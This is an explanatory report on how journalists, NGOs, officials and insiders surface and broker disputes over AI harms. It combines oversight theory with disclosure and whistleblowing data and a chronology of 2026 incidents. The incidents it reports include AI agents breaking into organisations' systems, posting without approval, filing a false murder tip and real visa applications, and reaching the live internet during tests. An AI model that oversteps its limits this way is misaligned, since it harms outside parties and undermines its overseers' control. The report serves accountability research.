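# How journalists, NGOs and public officials bring AI harms to light and broker disputes over them

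## Why AI harms reach the public through third parties

Journalists, civil society groups, company employees and public officials supply much of what the public knows about harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The company that runs a system keeps the records of what the system did and often has reasons not to publish them. The people affected may have no records, and some never learn that an AI system was involved. Someone else therefore has to connect what happened to them with what the system did. This work involves reporting the harm, gathering evidence and finding an authority that will consider it, and it sometimes leads to compensation or a new rule.

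An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or acted on outside people or systems without permission. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, instead describes incidents as harm events to individuals and society. Under that definition, a system that broke into a stranger's server but changed nothing might not count. The *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), from The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, lists inconsistent and unclear definitions first among the problems it identifies. Two counts of AI incidents may not be comparable if they use different definitions.

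A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An intermediary is a person or organisation, other than the developer or the harmed party, that brings a harm to public or regulatory attention or helps settle the dispute over it. Surfacing means making a harm known to people other than the developer and those directly affected. Brokering means helping a developer, affected people and regulators agree on facts, remedies or rules. One organisation can do both, but doing one can make the other harder. For example, a newspaper that publishes a company's internal messages is unlikely to chair confidential talks with that company soon afterwards.

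### The main actors

Four kinds of intermediary bring most AI harms to light and broker most of the disputes over them. They differ in what they can find out, what they can force a company to do, and what they stand to lose.

| Actor | What they can see | What they can compel | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | The product as any user meets it; court files; documents and accounts from sources | Nothing from a private company; records from public bodies, where freedom-of-information law allows | Lawsuits, lost access to the company, a mistaken story |
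| Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | Complaints from many affected people; their own tests of public products | Nothing directly; some can sue, or file complaints that an agency must consider | Legal costs, blocked accounts, the loss of a funder |
| Sympathetic officials | Whatever their office entitles them to request, and what outsiders bring them | Depending on the office: documents, testimony, fines, court orders | Political retaliation, lobbying, a ruling that they exceeded their powers |
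| Insiders | Internal logs, test results, messages and decisions | Nothing | Dismissal, lawsuits over confidentiality, exclusion from the industry |

People use the word "insider" for both ministry officials and engineers at AI companies. In the table, an insider is a current or former employee or contractor of a developer who has non-public knowledge of a harm or risk. A sympathetic official is a public official with relevant powers who chooses to take up an outsider's case. Advice that suits one can ruin the other, because the official has lawful authority over the company and answers to the public for using it, while the employee has no authority over the company and usually owes it a contractual duty of silence. An employee counts as an intermediary only when she acts apart from her employer; an engineer who drafts the company's own incident notice is acting for the developer.

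As the table shows, insiders know the most but have no power to compel anyone, while an official who can demand documents may not know which ones to demand. A case that makes progress therefore tends to pass from one party to another.

### Why the harmed person often cannot act alone

The sociology of law gives a good reason for third parties to complain on behalf of injured people. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat studied what happens to an injury before it reaches a lawyer or a court, and found that many injuries never get that far. They divided the path into three stages, and people drop out at every one. In naming, a person recognises that an experience has injured her. In blaming, she attributes the injury to the fault of some person or organisation, and so has a grievance. In claiming, she takes the grievance to whoever she holds responsible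 and asks for a remedy.

Suppose a recruitment firm uses software built on a frontier developer's model to rank job applicants, and the model marks down a woman for a gap in her employment caused by illness. Rejections are common, so she has no reason to see hers as an injury, and the matter ends there. If she does suspect the software, she could blame the recruitment firm that relied on the ranking, the vendor that wrote the software or the developer that trained the model, and each of them can blame the others. To make a claim, she needs evidence of how the model treated her application, but this is in logs that she either has no right to see or can't afford to sue for.

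Intermediaries can help at each of these points. A reporter who collects two hundred rejections can see a pattern that no single applicant could. An NGO may know from earlier cases which company controls which part of the system, and an official can demand the logs.

With other harms, victims know they have been injured but may not know that AI was involved. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, cite wrongful arrests that flawed facial recognition made possible. An innocent man who doesn't know that a computer program picked out his face will blame the arresting officer or a mistaken witness.

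Abercrombie and colleagues also observe that the public often fails to report AI harms and that developers have little incentive to report them either. Where no law or reporting standard applies, a company that acknowledges a harm risks legal, financial and reputational loss and gets little in return. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, likewise reports that developers and users disclose too little. Some of the companies' caution is defensible. Incident logs can contain users' private conversations, a detailed account of how a model got round a safeguard can show other people how to repeat it, and a statement made in the first days may turn out to be false. These are good reasons to be careful about what to publish and when, but much weaker reasons to tell nobody, since a regulator or an affected person can receive information that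 the general public does not.

An intermediary who names a harm on someone else's behalf can also name the wrong one, since Felstiner and his co-authors regard every stage of a dispute as subjective and unstable. A reporter with a good story about a biased algorithm may overlook the manager who gave the algorithm its instructions. An injured person who wanted an apology and a second interview may become the lead plaintiff in a campaign.

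### Why regulators rely on outsiders

Public authorities in most countries are poorly placed to find AI harms themselves. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed AI governance in 135 countries. Only 28 had set up independent oversight bodies, and there was evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a governance framework was active. Three older theories, none of them about AI, also give reasons why even a well-funded authority would rely on outsiders.

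In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways the United States Congress can supervise federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what an agency does, accuse it of breaking the law's purpose, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. They thought critics who accused Congress of neglecting oversight had looked for the first kind and missed the second. A rational legislator will mostly prefer fire alarms, because patrols take up time on conduct that troubles nobody, and a sample misses most of what goes wrong. With alarms, citizens and groups do much of the work of detecting violations, and the legislator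 who responds wins credit from a voter with a real complaint.

McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about legislators and agencies, so their fire-alarm argument applies to regulators and AI companies only by analogy. The analogy works well for harms that happen out in the world, where a parent, a patient or a hacked company can raise the alarm. It works badly when the only trace of an event is in a developer's own logs, because only employees are in a position to raise the alarm.

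In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite worried about regulators who actively monitor the same company year after year. Long acquaintance makes cooperation possible, which costs both sides less than constant litigation, but it also gives the company time to win the regulator over, a process known as capture. Their remedy, tripartism, makes a public-interest group a full third party to the relationship. The group has access to all the regulator's information, takes part in negotiations with the company, and has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute. To keep the group from being bought off too, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that rival groups be free to compete for its place.

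Few NGOs hold any such right against a frontier developer. Developers could fairly object to letting NGOs see a regulator's file on an advanced model, because the file may describe working methods of attack and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Competition among NGOs does not reduce that risk. Giving confidential access to a few named people would partly meet the objection, but the group could then no longer tell its own members everything it knew, and they would have to trust its judgement.

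*Activists Beyond Borders* (Keck and Sikkink, 1998) describes what domestic groups do when their own government will not listen. They take their information to allies abroad, who press their own governments or international bodies to put pressure on the government that refused. Keck and Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern. An NGO in a country with no AI regulator could do something similar by taking its evidence about an American company to a European authority or to the attorney general of an American state. Keck and Sikkink also found that campaigns about bodily harm to vulnerable people tended to succeed, especially when campaigners could tell a short and clear story about who had caused it. A teenager's death after months of conversation with a chatbot can make such a story, but many AI harms cannot, such as a slight bias across a million credit decisions, even though it may do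 more damage in total.

The theories differ over why officials fail to act, and an intermediary who misjudges the reason can waste a year. McCubbins and Schwartz see an official who is only busy and will act once somebody raises the alarm. If they are right, giving good evidence to the right official should be enough. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect the official to let the same evidence drop in friendly negotiations with the company unless an outsider took part. Keck and Sikkink would advise taking it to a different authority.

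### What companies put in their own filings

If developers reported incidents fully, much of the work that journalists, NGOs and public officials do to expose them would be unnecessary. Researchers can now check the reporting of companies with shares listed in the United States, which must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*), Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested how often publicly known AI incidents appear in the filings of the companies involved.

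The researchers started from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that its editors compile largely from press reports. It held 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026. The researchers could match 307 of these to 21 listed American companies, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three quarters of the matches. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following twelve months and recorded the most specific disclosure they could find.

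Companies specifically disclosed four incidents. For three more, the filing mentioned a resulting lawsuit or investigation without properly identifying the incident. Together these make up seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%. For another 278, the company had published only general language about the type of technology or the type of harm, and the language matched both in only 84 of those cases. For the remaining 22, the researchers found nothing related. All seven disclosures came from four companies: General Motors, Meta, Tesla and the property firm Zillow. Alphabet had 86 matched incidents and no disclosure of either kind.

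Incidents appeared in filings mostly because of their financial or legal consequences. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million from winding down a home-buying business that ran on an algorithm, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving car unit. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content and none of the 57 generative-AI errors. They also disclosed none of the 58 incidents in which the company had built the system but someone else had deployed it, which is a common position for a frontier developer. The researchers did not find that graver incidents appeared more often, but with only seven disclosed incidents they had little chance of detecting such a pattern.

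The count looks sound. The researchers read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found nothing their searches had missed. The three legal-consequence cases are the weakest part of the count, because a second coder disagreed with how all three were classified. On the strictest reading, the total falls from seven to five, which changes little.

Chincholikar and Chawla state plainly that none of this proves any company broke the law. Securities law asks whether a reasonable investor would think a fact important, and a chatbot's false statement about a private citizen may matter greatly to that person without affecting the share price. Listed companies have a specific duty to report material cybersecurity incidents, but the United States had no similar general duty for AI incidents during the study period. Company filings therefore don't provide a full record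 of AI harm, and no other source obviously does. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a campaign by The Future Society for a national AI incident database, modeled on the federal systems that track aviation incidents and medical device failures.

A deeper limit of the study is that an incident enters the database only after somebody outside the company, usually a reporter, has made it public. The 2.3% is therefore the share of publicly known incidents that also reached the filings. It does not measure how many incidents companies know about and reporters do not, because failures that engineers caught and fixed quietly appear in neither the database nor the filings. Even some very public events are missing. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, could not find an entry for the fall in Japanese and American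 share prices on 5 August 2024, which the International Monetary Fund linked to algorithmic trading. The researchers also excluded 243 incidents because the firms involved had no listed shares, and OpenAI and Anthropic had none for most of the period.

The study supports the claim that a person who read only the companies' filings would miss nearly everything the press found. Citing it as proof of the broader claim that the press finds most AI harms would be circular.

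### Who exposes wrongdoing in large companies

Evidence from corporate fraud is less circular, because researchers had a list of cases that did not depend on reporters having found them first. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) began with lawsuits that shareholders had brought against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They screened out the weak suits and kept 216 frauds from 1996 to 2004, which remain "alleged" because nearly all such suits settle without an admission. For each one, they read about 800 news items to find out who had first exposed it. In the Enron case, for example, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, who is remembered as the whistleblower.

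The company's management or board revealed the problem in 64 cases, and outsiders or employees exposed it in the other 152. The last column below weights each case by the fines and settlements that followed, so large frauds count for more.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet on a price fall) | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
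| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Employees exposed 26 frauds, as many as the auditors and the SEC combined, although detecting fraud was not part of most employees' jobs. Dyck and colleagues' explanation is that employees come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while a securities regulator has to look for it. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that as a result of speaking out they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what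 the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

The figures probably understate employees' role. When a newspaper broke a story without crediting a source, the researchers credited the newspaper, though they concede that an employee may have secretly tipped off the reporter. They also studied only frauds that were exposed, so the percentages don't show how many stayed hidden.

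This pattern may carry over to AI only in part. Short sellers and analysts, two of the larger groups in the table, make their living from share prices, so they have little reason to pursue a harm that doesn't affect a company's share price. No profession yet audits AI incidents as accountants audit books. Without these groups, more of the burden falls on employees, the press and industry regulators. New laws may change that, since watchdogs can evidently improve when they have a legal duty and something to lose by neglecting it. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress tightened the rules on auditors, and their share of detections rose from 6% to 24%, though the later figure rests on only 38 cases.

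The press result is a reason to doubt that reporters will catch most AI harms. The media rank first in the table when cases are weighted by size, but only level with industry regulators when cases are simply counted. Reporters went after big frauds at famous companies because those stories did more for their careers. Dyck and colleagues concluded that the press could not effectively monitor smaller companies or small and technical violations. Much of the harm from AI systems is small, technical and spread over many people.

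## The first report: where it comes from and who must be told

Somebody has to notice an AI incident before a reporter or an official can take it up, and the person harmed is often not the one who notices. In 2026, models from several frontier developers got into other organisations' computer systems, filled in government forms and sent the police a false tip about a murder. Most of these models were working as agents, able to take actions such as browsing websites and running programs, and most were being tested at the time. Some of the affected organisations learned what had happened only when the developer told them.

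### Who notices first

Users and their families are well placed to notice harm in a chatbot conversation, because the conversation stays on the user's phone or account, but they can see little of what happens to their data afterwards. Lidovky.cz, a Czech news site, reported that OpenAI's agents had mistakenly posted users' images on public image-sharing sites. The users had agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the company had first run the data through a filter meant to remove anything linking it to a particular user. OpenAI did not tell the news agency AFP whether the images showed recognisable people. A user whose image was posted would have had almost no way of finding out where it had gone.

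An organisation whose systems a model has entered may do better. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, suffered an attack from 11 to 13 July and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and told the public the next day. But Hugging Face is a technology company, and other victims have been less alert. When Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked into three organisations during tests, two of them had not noticed, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*.

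The Philadelphia police didn't know that an AI model had sent them a false murder tip until Anthropic, the model's developer, told them on 7 October. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had filled in a form on the department's website for unsolved murders. It claimed to recall someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page, though the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* explains that the model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions ruled out logging in or entering personal data but didn't cover submitting forms. The department's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a homicide investigator.

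Insiders can see failures that stay inside a company. In March, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they had no permission to see. Futurism credits the story to The Information and The Verge, and traces the details to company communications and an internal incident report. Meta told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent had only answered a question. Without the internal documents, the users whose data was exposed could not have known about the incident.

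First reports also come from outside testers. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had acted outside their instructions during its evaluations. The AI Incident Database lists the case as incident 1633 and names both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, which had reached the live internet. Also in August, Meta learned of a case involving its own model from Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm with about 35 employees that hosts security tests for AI developers. StartupCafe.ro, a Romanian business site citing CNBC, reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reached websites that should have been off limits during tests in environments Irregular hosted. Irregular blamed a single configuration problem. A firm that hosts tests for several developers can recognise a fault that each of them has met only once. But those developers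 also pay the firm, which gives it a reason to warn them and nobody else.

Developers hold the logs, and their own reviews find incidents that nobody outside had noticed. Anthropic found the three break-ins when it reviewed its test records after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) describes a later, larger search of about 481 million transcripts, or records of what a model wrote and did. It identified four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by one partner, in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. Even a company with complete records sometimes needs an outsider to tell it where to look. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with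 its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip in April 2026 alerted Anthropic to a problem involving contractors at its data-labelling vendors.

In two other cases, a company confirmed an incident after a newspaper had reported it. Google's Gemini got into three companies in May, and confirmation came in September, after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI confirmed a report in *The New York Times* that its agents had visited the websites of US federal agencies, but said they had obtained only public information. Reporters can't watch an agent at work inside a company's test system, so most stories of this kind probably depend on an employee, contractor, official or affected organisation that decided to talk. Crediting only the newspaper leaves out whoever noticed the incident first.

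### What to decide first

An intermediary who receives a first report needs to find out immediately whether the harm is continuing. One of Anthropic's test models submitted a visa application on the State Department's public website in May, and 19 more in August, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so the model used the real one. The department processed none of the applications, but anyone who had spotted the first could have prevented the other 19. When a harm is continuing, the developer usually has to be told at once, because only the developer can stop the model. A reporter who calls early may lose an exclusive. If the information came from an employee, the call can also reveal who that employee is, so the two should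 agree beforehand on what the caller will say.

The person who makes the first report is seldom the only one affected. In the Irregular cases, other customers of the same supplier were also at risk. It therefore helps to ask early what the affected system shares with others, such as a testing environment, a vendor or a version of a model. With a consumer product, every user who has the same setting switched on may be exposed.

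The people who can reduce the harm should be told first. An organisation whose systems a model has entered can repair the weakness and check what else the model touched, but it needs the dates and a description of what the model did. If somebody's life is in danger, the emergency services come first. A regulator or prosecutor can usually wait a few days unless the company is refusing to act. The general public can often wait longer, particularly while a security weakness is unfixed.

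Nobody needs to know the cause before sending the first notice. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that three American agencies published in October, which distinguishes cybersecurity incidents from control incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. Cases where a malicious user tricked the model into misbehaving do not count as control incidents. Outsiders can rarely tell in the first days which kind of incident has occurred. Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until four days later. A first notice that describes what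 happened and leaves the cause open is less likely to need a correction.

Somebody must also preserve the evidence while these decisions are being made, because the steps that stop a harm can destroy the record of it. Resetting a server or closing an account may erase the only trace outside the developer's logs. Many spam folders delete their contents after 30 days, and if the Philadelphia folder works that way, the police may have lost their copy of the false tip long before Anthropic called. Under the October guidance, developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and reconstruct what the agents did. An outsider can't do any of that for the company, but she can save the original message or page with its date, avoid editing it, and ask the developer in writing to keep its logs for the relevant period.

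### Nine incidents from 2026

The table gives the dates for nine incidents, in chronological order as far as the dates allow. A dash marks a date missing from the accounts named in the text. The summer date for OpenAI's visits to federal websites comes from the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public learned | Who made it public |
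|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: wrong advice from an in-house agent opens data to staff | March | Within days | — | About a week later | The Information and The Verge, from internal documents |
| Anthropic: Claude enters three organisations | April to July | Late July | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: Gemini enters three companies | May | — | — | September | *The Wall Street Journal*, then confirmed |
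| Anthropic: 20 visa applications | May (1) and August (19) | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Axios, from a State Department official; Anthropic the same day, without naming the department |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Found the attack itself by 16 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Philadelphia police, then Anthropic |
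| OpenAI: agents on US federal websites | Summer | — | — | September | *The New York Times*; OpenAI confirmed |
| Meta: model reaches the internet during a test | — | When Irregular told it | — | August | Meta |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: agents act on the live internet in UK government tests | — | — | — | August | UK AI Security Institute |

Outsiders were the first to tell the public in seven of the nine cases: reporters in four, affected organisations in two and a government tester in one. Developers were first in the other two, Anthropic's in July and Meta's in August, and Meta knew about its case only because Irregular had told it.

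A count of who first *found* the incident would look different. Anthropic's staff discovered the visa applications and the false tip in the company's own records, and the company told the State Department and the police. The Philadelphia police published first because Anthropic had told them two days earlier that its own report was coming. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* quotes the department saying that it was releasing the information "ahead of that publication" in the interests of transparency. This was not a case of a company hiding an incident and the police exposing it. Cases that a newspaper reported first fit that description better, but the public record doesn't show when the developer knew about them.

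The dates also suggest that one disclosure can lead to others. Hugging Face went public, OpenAI then traced the attack to its own agents, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records. According to StartupCafe.ro, Irregular connected the other developers' cases with the fault Anthropic had first disclosed. If Hugging Face had repaired its servers and kept quiet, as many companies do after an attack, several of the later cases might have stayed hidden much longer.

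### Why the known cases give no rate

Nobody can work out from nine cases how often frontier models cause incidents, because that would take a reliable count of incidents and a count of the occasions on which one could have happened, and neither exists. Anthropic's four evaluations out of 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, are a poor estimate of the rate because nobody outside the company knows how many of those transcripts came from models that had any way to reach the internet. The search could also find only what its designers had thought to look for. Anthropic published its results in early September and discovered the false tip on 28 September, when it was more than two months old.

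Developers that search harder also report more, and one that never looked would have a clean record. Anthropic accounts for three of the nine rows by itself and shares a fourth, which may reflect careful searching as much as careless testing. One AI expert quoted by Reuters suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that they missed or did not disclose, as Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports. Anthropic itself wrote that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" after finding that it had run contractors' conversations without its safety filters for biological weapons.

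Incident databases also differ in how they count. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats the three break-ins as one event. The AI Incident Database gives break-ins by different Claude models separate numbers, but uses a single number for the British case, which involved two developers' agents. Several of the known cases share a cause in Irregular's environment, so counting them as independent failures would exaggerate how often models escape on their own.

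All nine cases also involve agents or models with access to computer systems, so we can learn little from them about harm people suffer in conversations with chatbots. To calculate a usable rate for agents, developers would have to agree on a definition, count the tests in which a model could reach outside systems, and let someone else check a random sample of the logs.

### The October 2026 demand for notification

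On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its report on the visa forms, the police tip and several similar cases, the White House told all AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement and put safeguards in place. The statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full, came from the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had announced five days earlier. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The leaders told Anthropic in particular to be open with both the affected organisations and the public, and called the process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation".

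The tone changed suddenly. A month earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had cited unnamed sources who said the administration's new AI framework included no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models.

The task force cited no law empowering it to impose such a duty, and it named no penalty. Its statement referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, apparently the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that six companies signed voluntarily. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and an independent oversight committee. They did not promise to notify victims, and the accord cannot bind companies that did not sign it.

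An earlier American reporting rule had a clearer legal basis. In January 2024, the Commerce Department began requiring certain developers to report safety test results under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president impose some economic controls on companies. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) notes that industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation. President Trump revoked the order behind the rule in January 2025.

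The October demand is therefore best understood as a political instruction, since the government has not identified any legal force behind it. Companies still have reason to comply because Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate them under existing consumer protection law.

The steps that followed were more cautious than the statement. The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House account of the meeting indicated no discussion of new laws or rules. The officials assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On 16 October, the National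 Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued the guidance on control incidents, which opened channels for companies to report incidents and near-misses to them voluntarily. On 17 October, eight days after the task force had called notification "not optional", Clayton described a reporting process that officials were still developing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* says that the task force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory.

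Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian account of a Bloomberg story, cites an unnamed official on a White House meeting held on 12 November. It reports that the task force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, so that companies would report serious ones. Hoefer had pointed out a week earlier that a candid report shows what failed and when the engineers knew, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Limiting liability should produce more reports to the government, but it may also make it harder for the people harmed to hold a company to account. An agency that goes easy on a company also can't stop its victims from suing.

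iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported from Prague that the companies agreed on dates for the accord at a further meeting in early December. They are to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and the independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027. These dates concern supervision inside the companies and set no deadline for a developer to contact an affected organisation.

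A new statute could supply one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft Anthropic circulated in Congress that would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. A false tip in a spam folder would probably not count as major. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting. According to Rep. Lieu's office, a separate bill, which followed OpenAI's July disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees some signs that, after the November elections, mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, though he calls the evidence unclear.

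### How much delay is defensible

The Philadelphia police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Their complaint covers two delays with different causes. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police. The public learned of it two days later, 83 days after the event. A rule requiring immediate notification could have shortened the police's 81-day wait by at most nine days. Reducing the rest would have required better monitoring, which the task force's demand covers only in its general call for safeguards.

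Developers sometimes need time to contain an incident before they publish an account. The affected organisation should still hear about the incident at once, because it can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about. The need for containment also does little to explain the nine days in Philadelphia, because Anthropic stopped the automated test the day it found the tip, and the tip had exposed no weakness in the police's systems.

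An unfinished investigation is a more serious reason for delay, because early explanations can be incomplete. In July, Anthropic said the three break-ins happened because a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left its models connected to the internet. By September it had also found two recurring problems in the models' own behaviour: they tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. OpenAI expects its review of its agents' past activity to take months, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has admitted that the company was slower to examine and disclose incidents than he would have liked.

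But the uncertainty is mostly about causes, which the recipient of a false tip does not need to know. As soon as Anthropic had confirmed that the submission was real, it could have sent the police the date, the text of the form and a warning to disregard it. In its defence, the company was examining several agencies' cases at once and may have wanted to know how many there were before it called anyone. Because of the spam filter, the wait did no known damage, but nine days would have been a long time if a detective had been following the lead. In a statement quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the department similarly argued that its own safeguards did not make it less serious that an AI system had posed as a person with knowledge of a homicide.

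Some victims ask not to be identified. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of the organisations involved and limits the detail about each case, both because the organisations asked and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A private company that has just learned of a break-in can fairly claim the right to choose when its customers hear about it, and developers who ignored such requests would find victims less willing to help them investigate. A government agency has a weaker claim because it answers to the public for the security of its systems. The task force demanded full openness with the public but did not say what a developer should do when an affected organisation asks for confidentiality.

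Outsiders also cannot check whether a victim asked for anonymity, and the developer benefits from the silence too. Publishing the dates, the type of event and the number of organisations would let outsiders measure the delays without revealing the victims' names. A regulator who received the names in confidence could ask each organisation when the developer had told it and whether it wanted to stay anonymous.

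## Documenting a harm from outside the company

Most people who try to show that an AI system caused harm don't have the developer's logs, and many also lack the training. *From Hype to Reality*, by Fermiano and Goerg, surveyed 90 journalists in 32 countries for the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports reporting. Of these journalists, 53% named a lack of training as a barrier to covering AI in depth, 51% named a poor understanding of basic concepts, and only 34% named difficulty getting data or sources. The journalists had volunteered for the survey and half had already written about AI, so reporters in general may find the subject even harder.

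### Six kinds of evidence

An outsider can gather six main kinds of evidence without the developer's cooperation.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | How the developer is likely to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests of the public product | That the product behaves this way under stated conditions, and how often | How often ordinary users meet the behaviour | The prompts were contrived or broke the terms of service; the current version behaves differently |
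| Samples of public outputs | How common a type of output is among those posted publicly | What users produce in private, or whether the people shown agreed to it | The definition is too broad, or software mislabelled the outputs |
| Chat logs from users or families | What the system wrote to one person | That the conversation caused what happened next, or that others had one like it | The excerpts are selective, or the user got round the safeguards |
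| Leaked documents | What the company knew, planned or allowed | How the product behaved in practice | The document is a draft, out of date or mistaken |
| Court filings | What one side alleges; later, what witnesses swore and internal records contain | That an allegation is true, unless a court has found so | It denies the claims and asks the judge to seal the exhibits |
| Public-records requests | What a public body received, bought or heard from the company, and when | What happened inside the company | It claims trade secrets and asks the agency to withhold the records |

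A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one screenshot shows only that it can give that answer. To estimate how often it fails, a tester should fix the wording in advance, use a fresh account, send the same prompt many times, and report every result with the date, country and model version. A hundred tests without a failure don't prove that a chatbot never fails, because one that fails 3% of the time will still pass all hundred about one time in twenty.

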